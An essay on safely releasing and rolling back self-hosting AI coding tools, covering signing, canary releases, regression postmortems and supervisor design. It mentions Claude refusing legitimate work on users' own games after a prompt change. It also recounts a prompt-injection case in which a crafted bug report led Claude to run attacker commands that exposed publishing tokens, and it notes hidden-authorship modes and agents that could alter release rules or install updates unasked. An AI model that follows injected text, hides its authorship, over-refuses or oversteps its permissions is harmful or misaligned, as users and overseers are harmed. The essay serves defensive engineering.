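If the agent can change the instructions that the release system follows, it could get the system to sign the wrong file without ever seeing the signing key. A person should have to approve any change to those instructions, just as for changes to the acceptance gate.

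In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, an open-source coding tool. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) traces the incident to December 21, 2025, when the Cline team set up an automatic job in which Claude sorted incoming bug reports. Anyone could submit a report, and Claude could run commands while reading it, so an attacker could write a report that tricked Claude into running harmful ones. The job had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared stored files with the nightly release job, which had access to the publishing passwords.

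Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on January 1, but the team took no action until he made it public on February 9. The team then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing the passwords. However, it deleted the wrong publishing token (a password for software) for npm, the public registry where Cline publishes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active tokens, so the team thought it had finished.

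On February 17, someone used that token to publish Cline 2.3.0, which included an added instruction to install another program, OpenClaw. OSV's public security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) confirms the date and the change. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, and Rizwan reports no harm to users' data. The team published a corrected version about eight hours later.

Checking the hash of Cline's main program file would not have revealed the added instruction, because it was in a different file and the main file was identical to the one in the previous release. A signature or hash therefore has to cover the whole package. A provenance check would have caught the release, since it had not come from Cline's build system, but only if users' computers had required a provenance record. Cline's releases have included these records since version 2.4.0.

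Provenance might not have stopped an attacker who used the original weakness to take over the release job, because the record would have named the correct job. Preventing that kind of takeover requires the separation between builds that SLSA mandates at level 3. Cline has removed the shared files from every job that handles publishing passwords, and it no longer uses Claude to sort bug reports. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and when it replaces a password it now checks that the old one no longer works.

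Rizwan compares letting an agent run commands while it reads strangers' text to letting every GitHub user run those commands. The comparison also applies to an agent that fixes bugs in its own tool, since many of its tasks begin with a user's bug report.

### A package that exposed its own source

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) explains that version 2.1.88 on npm included a source map, a file that developers use to trace errors in compressed code back to the original. The map pointed to a complete copy of the source that anyone could download from Anthropic's online storage. The copy contained about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code.

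*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the leak to a packaging mistake caused by human error and said no customer data or passwords were involved. A security researcher suggested to Nolan that someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025.

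ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* reports a more specific cause from Boris Cherny, who blamed the release process rather than any individual and said the team had already improved the automation.

A signature would not have prevented this release, because Anthropic did publish it. Provenance probably wouldn't have either, since a record can correctly describe how a company built a package that contains the wrong file. A reproducible build would have reproduced the mistake. The useful check is to have a program compare the finished package with a list of permitted files just before publication. InfoQ recommends such a list, or a trial run that shows the contents first. The same check could have flagged Cline's new installation instruction if it also compared each file with the approved source.

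Better automation should stop people from forgetting a step, but it can also repeat a mistake in every release. If Claude Code writes the packaging script, it shouldn't also control the list of permitted files. Any sealed tests stored with the source code would have become public in the same accident, and a later model could learn the answers from the copies.

An unrelated attack on the same day showed the limits of checking only one's own package. For about three hours, npm distributed malicious versions of axios, a library that Claude Code used. InfoQ warns that anyone who installed or updated Claude Code from npm then might have received one. SLSA rates each package separately, so a high level for Claude Code would not have covered axios. A company can reduce this risk by pinning the exact hash of every library and bundling the libraries into the file it signs. Anthropic's npm package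 now installs the same compiled program as Anthropic's own installer, and the signed manifest covers that program.

### Which version wrote the code

Engineers usually can't use a build record to find everything that a faulty version of a coding tool wrote. SLSA defines source code as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons" and doesn't trace its origin any further back. Code that a tool wrote and no person read doesn't fit this definition.

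SLSA 1.2 adds a second set of levels for how changes enter the source code. As Smith (2025) describes them, level 1 requires a version-control system, level 2 a reliable history of changes, level 3 constant enforcement of the project's rules, and level 4 review by two trusted people. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, where human review is optional, would not reach level 4. Even level 4 doesn't require a company to record which model wrote a change.

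A self-hosting tool needs a fuller record for each change. It should include the model and its version, the harness version, the instruction files in use, any other sessions that reviewed the change, and the person who approved it. The model's name alone isn't enough because the harness also affects the code, as Roesner and Kohno's experiments showed. A company could store the record as a signed in-toto statement linked to the change.

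The system that runs the session should create this record, since the model can leave things out of its own description. The exposed source of Claude Code contained an "Undercover Mode" for work on public projects. According to InfoQ, the model had instructions in this mode not to mention internal codenames, unreleased version numbers or that it was an AI. There may be good reasons to keep codenames secret, but readers could not tell from the description of a change which version wrote it.

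The record also becomes harder to use as the code changes. Version 49 may move a faulty line that version 48 wrote, and version 50 may copy it into another file. A search for version 48's changes would find the original line but not the copy, so engineers still have to search the code for the faulty pattern.

### Whether a new version inherits the old one's credentials

A new version may also receive the access people gave the old one. Claude Code stores a user's settings and list of allowed tools outside the program file, so they normally survive an update. If a user let version 48 run a command without asking, version 49 may be able to do so too. This is convenient, but the user based that decision on experience with version 48.

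*ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related question about robots: whether a certificate for one version should still apply after an update. The system identifies each robot's controlling agent by a hash of its basic instructions, policies, assigned persona, runtime version and the names of its capabilities, but not their version numbers. If engineers update the robot's "grasp" capability from version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, the hash and the certificate stay the same.

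They tested this on a simulated robot arm. The identity did not change in any of 100 trial updates, while a variant that included the version numbers went through three identities in each update. In 50 further trials, they made the system crash partway through an update, and it returned to the old version every time.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a capability can behave completely differently under the same identity. For example, a new version of "grasp" might use much more force. By the same rule, a coding tool would keep its identity even if its new edit command dropped the last line of long files, because the command is still called "edit". But adding one harmless sentence to the basic instructions would change the identity.

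Their argument for a stable identity is mostly about the overhead of changing it. If a million robots each have one update a week, issuing a new identity for each update would mean notifying insurers, regulators and owners of a million changes a week. A company that builds a coding tool doesn't have this problem, because only a few of its own machines need access to the source and release systems. Even with 18 releases a week, each of those machines would need only 18 new sets of credentials.

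It is therefore safer to tie a coding tool's credentials to the exact hash of each version. A candidate version would start without the current version's passwords and receive temporary ones for its work, such as reading a test repository. It would get permission to change the tool's source only after passing the acceptance gate. No version would have access to the key that signs releases.

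## Releasing a new version in stages

A faulty release does just as much harm with a valid signature, so companies usually give a new version to a few people first. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guide to running online services, attributes most of the company's incidents to new programs or configurations.

### Five stages

Automated tests come first because they take minutes and harm nobody. They catch faults that someone has thought to check for, such as an edit command that damages long files. They rarely include a session left open overnight or a laptop with an unusual set of libraries.

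Next, the company's staff use the candidate for their daily work, which programmers call dogfooding. They notice answers that are technically correct but unhelpful, and can show the problem to the engineers directly. But they aren't typical users. According to Every, a technology publication, OpenAI's employees have no token limits, and many get models before the public does. Vaughan (2026) notes that OpenAI described its internal environment as "unusually favourable" in a paper. Staff without token limits could easily miss a fault that uses up a customer's allowance too quickly.

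A canary release then gives the candidate to a small share of users, while the others keep the current version and serve as a control group. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall failure rate is 1%. A canary is best at revealing sudden, obvious failures on machines the company doesn't own. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a fivefold rise in crashes and an extra 200 milliseconds of delay as examples, and describes a stage lasting a few hours to a day. Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents.

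After that, the company offers the release on an early channel for people who want new features as soon as possible. Their projects and habits vary far more than the staff's, and they use the version long enough to run into faults that take days to appear. They also complain about features that work as designed but were a bad idea.

The last stage is a stable channel that receives each release after a delay. The delay protects stable-channel users by letting people on the early channel run into faults first. This protection depends on enough people staying on the early channel and on someone identifying a fault before the delay ends.

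### The channels of Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code's default channel, "latest", offers every release as soon as it is out. Its "stable" channel offers a version that is typically about a week old and skips releases with major regressions. Anthropic says "stable" fits most users, and its commands for installing Claude Code through Linux package managers select that channel. Anthropic's own installer selects "latest".

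OpenAI publishes alpha builds of Codex for people who ask for them and stable releases for everyone else, but it has no delayed channel. OpenAI's instructions encourage its engineers to "cut alphas liberally" but call for more caution with public releases. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Release Channels and Version Management*, counts more than 300 releases between January and June 2026, including 14 alphas in three days. In February the maintainers closed a request for a setting to choose between channels, and recommended pinning a particular version instead.

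A "stable" release of Codex is just the newest one for general use. *Install and Update Codex CLI* (Crosley, 2026) lists six stable releases between October 1 and October 15, 2026, the last of which came out less than two days after the newest alpha. On October 15, the Windows package manager winget was three releases behind because requests to list the newer versions were still waiting. An accidental delay like this keeps both faults and fixes from reaching users.

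OpenAI also releases individual features in stages. OpenAI's *Feature Maturity* defines four labels, from "under development" to "stable", so a stable release can include an experimental feature that people use at their own risk.

### How many sessions a canary needs

If a fault occurs in a share *p* of sessions, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A fault that occurs in one session in 5,000 therefore needs about 15,000 sessions for a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

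If a tool has a million sessions a day and the canary gets 1% of them, the canary needs a day and a half to reach 15,000 sessions. Claude Code's versions 2.1.196 to 2.1.200 came out on five successive days in the summer of 2026, according to the timeline in Alders's *Claude Code* (2026). At that pace, the next release is ready before the canary has finished. Google strongly advises against running two canaries at once, because their effects can mix. A company that releases daily therefore has to enlarge the canary or let more rare faults through.

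The formula can also be too optimistic, since sessions aren't always independent. Suppose a fault depends on how a machine is set up and affects one machine in 5,000. If the 15,000 sessions come from 1,500 people with one machine each, the canary has only about a 26% chance of including an affected machine. A fault that needs an hour of inactivity can't appear in a canary that lasts 30 minutes.

### Why a fault can appear without anyone noticing

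A single crash may be enough to reveal a fault, because it leaves a record of where the program failed. But many faults in a coding tool look like the ordinary bad answers that every version sometimes gives. If one affected user in 50 reports the problem, and the fault occurs in one session in 5,000, it would take about 750,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of at least one report.

Comparing the canary with the control group doesn't help much with a fault this rare. Suppose 10% of sessions already end badly and the fault raises that to 10.02%. The company would need about 35 million sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

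OpenAI had this difficulty in autumn 2025, when users complained that Codex was getting worse but neither staff use nor the main product statistics showed it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a group of engineers spent a week testing possible causes. They found several small problems, including a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions. A fault that affects 0.25% of sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,200 sessions, so users had probably seen this one many times before the team traced it.

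The investigation missed another fault, which had been in Codex since October 1. johnzfitch explains in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* that a security measure in release builds removed settings that tell programs where to find their libraries. On some machines, programs that Codex started then used slower libraries, and one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. Codex showed no error message, so users only noticed that it felt slow. An outside developer found the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

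Releasing changes gradually can itself make faults harder to trace. Companies often use feature flags, switches that turn a change on for only some users. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and a fault may appear in only a few of them. OpenAI's team removed more than 60 flags during its investigation and planned to remove another 80.

### Three changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's postmortem, its account of what caused the spring complaints about Claude Code, came out on April 23, 2026. It gives these dates for the three changes:

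| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Days in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning cleared after an idle hour | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

At least one of these changes was in use on 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20.

Anthropic lowered the default effort setting because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown that lower effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits for most tasks. The company thought this was worthwhile, but users disagreed. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company eventually changed it back.

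The second change was meant to reduce the cost of resuming an old session. Claude Code normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with each request, so that Claude has the reasons for its previous edits. Anthropic's servers keep recent text in a cache, where it costs less to process, but drop it after a period of inactivity. The change was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

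Because of a bug, Claude Code kept clearing Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even its reasoning about the current step. It became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances faster than expected.

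In the third change, Anthropic instructed Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic added the instruction because the new Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. The instruction made Claude's coding worse with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed them

The bug in the second change got past several human and automated reviews, three kinds of automated checks, and use by staff. Sessions left idle for an hour are routine for some people, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones.

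Two unrelated changes also hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers. One was a server experiment that ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested builds meant for the public. Finding the cause took more than a week.

Anthropic's automated reviewer later found this bug when it used Opus 4.7, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The stronger model came too late to help because Anthropic released it six days after fixing the bug.

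The length limits passed several weeks of internal testing because the usual evaluations didn't show the damage. A 3% drop in performance appeared only when engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. A small test set easily misses a loss of that size. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 tasks a day, which means a change has to reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points with 350 tasks and 2.3 with 1,400.

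Users reported the decline long before Anthropic could explain it. The three changes affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. At first, the company had trouble distinguishing these reports from normal complaints. Some users told Fortune (2026) that the company's responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

Anthropic doesn't say whether people or Claude wrote the three changes, and it doesn't blame AI-written code for any of them.

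### Laurenzo's audit

Before the postmortem appeared, Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, had already measured a decline. Her audit covers 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 Claude Code session files. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies her as the author of a widely read complaint on GitHub.

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reports that Claude read 6.6 files per edit from January 30 to February 12 and 2.0 from March 8 to March 23. The share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A script that detected Claude stopping early or refusing responsibility for a fault triggered 173 times in 17 days. The GitHub user benvanik posted a copy of the report with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data", so the sessions may not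 be Laurenzo's own.

Most of this decline came before any of the changes in the postmortem. The number of files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The audit attributes the decline to shorter reasoning and links it to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny replied on Hacker News that this update changed only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to a February 9 change that let Opus 4.6 set the length of its own reasoning. Anthropic didn't list the February 9 change among its mistakes.

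The audit has no control group, and Google warns that such before-and-after comparisons are risky because other things may have changed too. The user went from running 1–3 sessions at a time to running 5–10 or more. The good period also includes only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the bad one. The script's record of zero alerts before March 8 is weak evidence because the user wrote the script in response to the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms closely match Anthropic's three causes, but that the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim.

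Even so, the audit's method could make a canary more sensitive. A program can count how many files a tool reads before each edit without waiting for complaints. A fall from 6.6 files to 2.8 would probably show up after far fewer sessions than a 3% drop in successful tasks. Engineers would then know where to look for a problem, though the fall wouldn't prove that the work had become worse, because a better tool might need to read less.

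### What Anthropic promised

In the postmortem, Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build and to give its automated reviewer access to related repositories. It also promised to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, to keep testing the effect of individual lines, and to limit changes meant for one model to that model. Any change that might make Claude less capable would get a longer trial, more evaluations and a gradual rollout.

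These measures fit the causes well, but they don't cover every kind of bad release. On July 1, version 2.1.198 of Claude Code started going ahead if a user didn't answer a question within 60 seconds. Alders found no mention of this in the release notes. About six hours after the notes appeared, a user filed a complaint, and Anthropic reversed the behaviour on July 3. Alders, who had Claude do most of the research for his account, doesn't know whether a person or an AI designed, wrote or reviewed the feature. The tests may all have passed, because the feature seems to have worked as intended.

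Prompt changes still cause trouble. In October 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt for Opus 5.5 to stop it from copying specific video games. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), users complained that Claude was refusing to work on their own games. An Anthropic employee asked them to send him examples.

### When the testers also write the next version

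Staff who test a new version of a self-hosting tool may also use that version to write the next one, so a small loss of quality can get into the source code before anyone notices it.

Suppose an engineer asks a version of Claude Code with the idle-session bug to change the permission check, then goes to lunch. Before the break, Claude decided to keep an odd-looking line because it blocks a dangerous command. After the break, Claude no longer has that reasoning and deletes the line. Fixing the idle-session bug later won't restore it. The postmortem doesn't report any such damage to Claude Code's source.

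A second invented example shows why such damage is hard to detect. A team merges 200 changes a day, and 2% of them contain a serious fault. A slightly worse version of the tool raises that to 2.5%. Over 15 days of staff use, the team merges 3,000 changes, with 75 serious faults instead of 60. Even if the team immediately learned which changes were faulty, it would need about 13,800 changes from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take 69 days with each version, so the 15 extra faults would be in the source long before the team could reliably tell that the new version was worse.

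A tool can also go through many releases in that time. Between April 10 and April 20, Claude Code's version number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116. At that pace, about 22 versions would have come out during the 15 days of the idle-session bug.

A tool that has become worse may also be worse at investigating its own decline. Tibo writes that OpenAI's inquiry "would not have been possible without Codex", which helped to run evaluations and analyse data. Claude likewise produced the audit of Claude Code. An older version or a different tool would be safer for this work, and its results could be used to check the suspect version's.

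### Writing releases with an older version

A company can avoid much of this exposure by writing the tool's source with an older version that has already proved reliable, much as Rust's developers start each build from a pinned earlier compiler. It is hard to decide how old that version should be. A delay of one week would have kept out the length limits, which lasted four days, but not the idle-session bug or the lower default effort. A delay of about five weeks would have kept out all three, but Codex's library fault lasted 100 days. Age also doesn't show that a version is reliable unless people have been looking for faults in it.

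Pinning the program to one version also doesn't prevent changes to the servers it relies on. Willison reports that in August 2025, a faulty update to Anthropic's model servers made Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. Using an older version of Claude Code would not have avoided the problem.

How much speed a team loses by staying on an older version depends on what the newer one adds. If each week's releases made engineers 0.5% faster, staying six weeks behind would reduce their output by about 3%, or six changes a day for the team in the example. The slightly worse version added one serious fault a day. The delay would therefore be worthwhile during such a decline if finding and repairing a serious fault took more work than six ordinary changes, which seems likely for a fault in an updater or a permission check. When there is no such decline, the team would lose the same output without any benefit.

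Users may lose less by waiting for a new version if only the harness has changed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found no significant improvement in the share of bugs that Qwen Code fixed over 35 releases. But Tibo reports that one Codex release used about 10% fewer tokens with no loss of performance.

Choosing which version engineers should use is harder when a new model launches. Anthropic warns that a new model can require a newer version of Claude Code than the stable channel provides. Engineers who stayed on the older version would then be unable to use the new model to write or review code.

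A reasonable compromise is to use the older version for the tool's own source and the newest version for everything else, such as internal websites and experiments. Staff would still test the newest version every day. If a new model is much better at finding faults, it can review changes without writing them. The company can also give both versions the same real requests for changes to the tool's source and merge only the older version's code. This uses more model time, but it shows engineers how well the newest version handles those requests.

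## Replacing the running version and going back

An older version helps only if the computer can switch back to it. If the newest version crashes at startup, any code it contains for fetching a replacement never runs.

### Why the supervisor has to be a separate program

A separate program, the supervisor, has to keep running throughout the replacement. It starts the new version, checks that it works and brings back the old one if it doesn't. The old version could start the new one just before exiting, but it would not be running to undo the change if the new version crashed ten seconds later.

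Two faulty releases of Claude Code had different outcomes because only one left the updater working. On April 25, 2026, version 2.1.120 crashed when users resumed an earlier session. According to Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026), a copy of the official status notice, Anthropic used the automatic updater to move those users back to 2.1.119, and the incident lasted 50 minutes. In August, version 2.1.243 crashed on some Linux systems even when users only checked its version number. Aident's *Claude Code 2.1.243 Segfaults on Linux* warns that running the default installer again could download the same faulty file. Users had to run the installer, which is separate from Claude Code, and have it install the stable channel's version.

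Switching versions can be simple. Anthropic makes the `claude` command a link to one of several installed versions, so going back means pointing the link at an older file. It is harder to ensure that something can still move the link.

A self-hosting tool should also not be allowed to change its supervisor. Rollback code rarely runs, so a tool tidying its own source could easily mistake it for dead code and remove it. Nothing would seem wrong until the next bad release. Engineers can keep the supervisor small, change it by hand and never update it at the same time as the tool, so that at least one of the two is always a version they have already used.

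### How MOSS rewrites OpenClaw

MOSS, which Cai and colleagues presented in May 2026, has a supervisor of this kind. MOSS rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people use through Slack, Discord and other services. OpenClaw runs in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds a program and everything it needs, while the supervisor runs outside it on the host machine.

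MOSS starts from failures in real use. A scheduled job scans recent conversations and saves the passages where OpenClaw did badly, and users can flag a bad answer themselves. By default, a batch closes when it has eight passages. A coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex then works on that batch in seven stages:

1. **Locate:** diagnose the failures without proposing a fix.
2. **Plan:** identify the root cause and list the files to change.
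3. **Plan-Review:** approve the plan, or reject it as misdirected or too narrow.
4. **Implement:** write the code as a single change.
5. **Code-Review:** compare the code with the plan. After a rejection, MOSS discards the code and the coding tool tries again.
6. **Task-Evaluate:** score the candidate on four to seven points per task.
7. **Verdict:** decide whether the batch is fixed, needs more work, or is beyond what the model or the harness can do.

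An ordinary program controls the order of the stages and stops the loop when the scores no longer improve. MOSS can also give each stage to a different coding tool, so Codex could review what Claude Code wrote.

Before stage 6, the supervisor builds the candidate and starts several temporary containers from it. Each container is cut off from the live assistant and its network, and repeats the failed tasks several times. These trials can reveal faults that appear only when the program runs, such as two operations finishing in the wrong order. They use the build that users would get, but not the users' saved data, so the candidate first runs on that data after the switch.

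If the verdict is good, MOSS notifies the user and waits. The user can read the plan, the code changes and the scores before agreeing. However, OpenClaw normally runs the command to install the update after the user agrees in conversation. It could presumably run the command by mistake without being asked, so it would be safer to send the user's confirmation straight to the supervisor. The coding tool also runs on the same host as the supervisor, so the supervisor is safe only if MOSS confines the coding tool to OpenClaw's files.

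### The health checks

Once the user agrees, the supervisor restarts OpenClaw from the new build and watches it for up to 90 seconds. Every five seconds it checks that the program has sent a sign of life within the last 30 seconds, that the container is running, and that two status commands succeed. If all the checks pass three times in a row, the supervisor commits the update. If the 90 seconds run out first, it goes back to the last-known-good version.

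The supervisor looks up the fallback version in a separate record, because the request to install the update might be out of date. If an old request listed a broken version as the fallback, the supervisor could keep returning to it.

The rule gives a slow program time to start, but it is lenient. With about 18 checks in 90 seconds, a version that failed half of them at random would still have about a 75% chance of passing three in a row. A version can also pass as soon as ten seconds after its first successful check, so a crash half a minute later would come too late to trigger a rollback.

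A company shouldn't mark a new version as last-known-good as soon as it passes its tests. If a fault appeared an hour later, the last-known-good record would point to the faulty version. It is safer to keep the earlier version as the rollback target until the new one has done several days of real work.

### What the MOSS result shows

Cai and colleagues tried MOSS on four benchmark tasks, and OpenClaw's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one round. The coding tool had found that OpenClaw mixed up the results when it looked up several items in one command. Its fix, which added 177 lines and removed one, blocked such commands and added a hint about handling long results.

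The same four tasks were used to find the failures to repair and to score the repaired version. They consisted of two tasks, each in Chinese and English. One asked OpenClaw to work out which urgent support tickets had missed their deadlines, and the other asked it to find out why a shop's restocking had failed. The score on the English restocking task rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the Chinese version reached only 0.46. The average for the other three tasks rose from 0.27 to 0.51, and none of them reached the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75.

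There are no scores for other tasks, so nobody knows whether blocking combined commands made OpenClaw worse at work where such commands are useful. The result is decent evidence that the repair loop can fix a known problem. However, the trial didn't test the user's judgement, because Cai and colleagues automated the user's consent, and it didn't test the rollback, because the new version passed its health checks.

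### Two failures that rollback could not repair

In March 2025, soon after Claude Code's launch, its updater damaged some users' computers. Techzine's *Bug in Claude Code led to faltering hardware* reports that the fault affected people who had installed the tool with administrator rights. The updater's commands then changed system directories that are normally off limits, and some machines crashed. One remedy was to repair the files from a separate "rescue instance". Anthropic removed the commands and linked to a troubleshooting guide.

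Anthropic's *Common installation issues* shows how much work such a repair can take. If a command has changed the ownership of the system's program files, `sudo`, the command that grants administrator rights, may stop working. The user then has to restart in recovery mode or from a USB stick, restore the ownership and permissions, and preferably reinstall the affected packages. Returning to the previous version of Claude Code would not have fixed the damage, because it was outside the tool. An updater should run without administrator rights so that it can't cause such damage.

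The second failure came on January 7, 2026, when Claude Code 2.1.0 was released and users found that the program wouldn't start. *claude code outage* explains that Claude Code downloaded its changelog, a text file listing the changes in each version, and read the version numbers from the headings. Earlier headings had looked like "2.0.76", but the new one was "2.1.0 (2026-01-07)", and the code for comparing version numbers couldn't handle the date.

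Users still on 2.0 versions had the same crash because their program downloaded the same changelog, so going back to an older version didn't help. Anthropic fixed the crash within two hours by removing the date from the changelog, but the weakness remained in the program.

Version 2.1.0 would have passed a test run before the changelog changed. To catch this kind of fault, engineers have to give the program damaged copies of every file it downloads and check that it still starts. The changelog isn't essential, so the program could have skipped it. The last-known-good record should also cover any remote settings and files the program needs at startup, since restoring the program alone may not restore its behaviour.

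### A rollback test plan

A company that has never tried its rollback can't be confident that it works. The following tests cover six ways a rollback can fail. Engineers should run them on spare machines before each release, using deliberately faulty builds where necessary.

| Test | How to cause the problem | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted update | Cut the power at random moments during installation | The computer starts the old version or the new one, never a mixture |
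| Crash at startup | Install a build that exits at once, then one that exits after 40 seconds | The supervisor restores the last-known-good version without the tool's help |
| Old version reading new data | Use the new version for a day, then go back | The old version opens the saved sessions and settings, or leaves them undamaged |
| Full disk | Fill the disk before the download, and again before the switch | The update stops, and the old version still works |
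| Failed updater | Install a build whose updater does nothing | The supervisor can still install another version |
| Fault that passes health checks | Install a build that drops the last line of long files | An engineer can order a rollback that reaches every user |

An updater can survive an interruption if it puts the new version in its own folder, checks the files, and only then points the link to that version. Leftover files can still cause trouble. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* describes a crash that left behind a lock file, which marks a program as already running. If the operating system had since given the crashed program's ID number to another program, Claude Code's background agents never started again.

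A crash at startup is the hardest failure for a self-updating program to recover from, though it is the simplest for an outside supervisor to handle. On February 25, 2026, the Claude desktop app would not open for some users, who had to download the corrected version from the website (Anthropic, *Claude Desktop failing to open for some users*, 2026). A build that crashes after 40 seconds is a useful second test because it would probably pass MOSS's health checks.

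Companies often test whether a new version can read old data, since every update depends on it. Even so, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.86* lists a fix for sessions created before 2.1.85 that users could no longer resume. Rolling back requires the old version to read data written by the newer one. Engineers can arrange this in two steps. They first ship a release that can read the new format but still writes the old one. A later release starts writing the new format once every version they might roll back to can read it. Restoring a backup from before the update also works, but it loses whatever the user has done since.

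When the disk is full, an updater may delete old versions to make room, but it should never delete the last-known-good one. If the supervisor runs out of space while directly overwriting the record that names this version, it may leave an empty file. It should write the new record to a separate file first, then replace the old file with it.

A release with a broken updater can go unnoticed until the next release, because the previous version's updater installs it. The fault appears only when users try to install the next version. In September 2025, a change to how the code editor Zed read settings accidentally broke its automatic updates. Zed's *Auto Update Post-Mortem* (2025) tells users to start the update by hand or download the program again. Before releasing version 49, for example, engineers should have it install a dummy version 50 and then return to version 48.

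Claude Code 2.1.27 had a memory leak, so it used more and more memory as it ran. A program with a leak can start normally and pass a short health check. Anthropic's *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27* (2026) lists upgrading to 2.1.29 as the remedy. Engineers can make health checks more demanding by adding a small real job, such as editing a 2,400-line file and comparing the result with the correct one. For faults that still get through, the last test should measure how long it takes from the first complaint to the last user's return to the old version, which depends partly on how quickly people act.

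### Checking before release or rolling back afterwards

In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches by deliberately introducing bad versions. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to put a peg into a hole, in four runs of 13 rounds each. Each round produced a new version of the robot's skills. In rounds 5, 8 and 11 of each run, they damaged the new version by adding random noise to its parameters, making 12 damaged versions in all.

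The study compared three policies for replacing the running version. The first accepted every new version. The second tested the new version and the current one in 30 fresh trials each, and accepted the new one only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. The third accepted every new version but went back to an earlier one if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

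| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average drop in reward when a damaged version arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | none | 14.5% |
| Check before release | 12 of 12 | no drop |
| Roll back afterwards | 9 of 12 | 17.6% |

The check's perfect score means little, because Qin and colleagues chose damage severe enough for it to detect. Its 22.5% rejection rate for versions they hadn't damaged is more informative. The rates in the four runs were 0%, 0%, 40% and 50%. Some of the rejected versions may have been worse anyway, since ordinary training can also go wrong.

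Rollback never triggered without cause. It caught all three damaged versions in each of three runs, but none in the fourth, where the drops in reward were just too small to trigger it, at between 6% and 13.4% below the recent median. In further tests with milder damage, rollback never triggered when the average drop was below about 10%. It also couldn't prevent the initial loss, because it reacts only after a bad version is in use. Reward recovered in about one round with or without rollback, because further training usually repaired the damage. A coding tool has no such tendency to recover, so rollback is probably more useful there.

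The experiment didn't test for slow decline. A moving baseline can miss it, and so can an acceptance test that compares each release only with the one before. If each version earns 7% less reward than the last, it is always less than 14% below the median of the previous three, so rollback never triggers. After ten versions, the robot would have lost more than half its performance.

Qin and colleagues recommend a check before release, with rollback as a backup. This makes sense for coding tools too, though the exact rates from a simulated robot won't carry over. The check keeps most bad versions away from the source code, and rollback limits the damage from those it misses.

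### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback restores the program, but not everything the program has changed. The new version may have converted saved sessions, edited settings or written bad advice into its memory files. MOSS keeps the user's data in place during a switch, which preserves their work but also leaves any damage there after a rollback.

Actions outside the computer are harder to undo because, as Lonkar points out, restoring an earlier configuration can't reverse them. An engineer can withdraw a bad change from another project, but can't unsend an email or recover a deleted database without a backup. During a new version's first days, the harness could require a person's approval before any such action. This would slow down only a small part of the tool's work.

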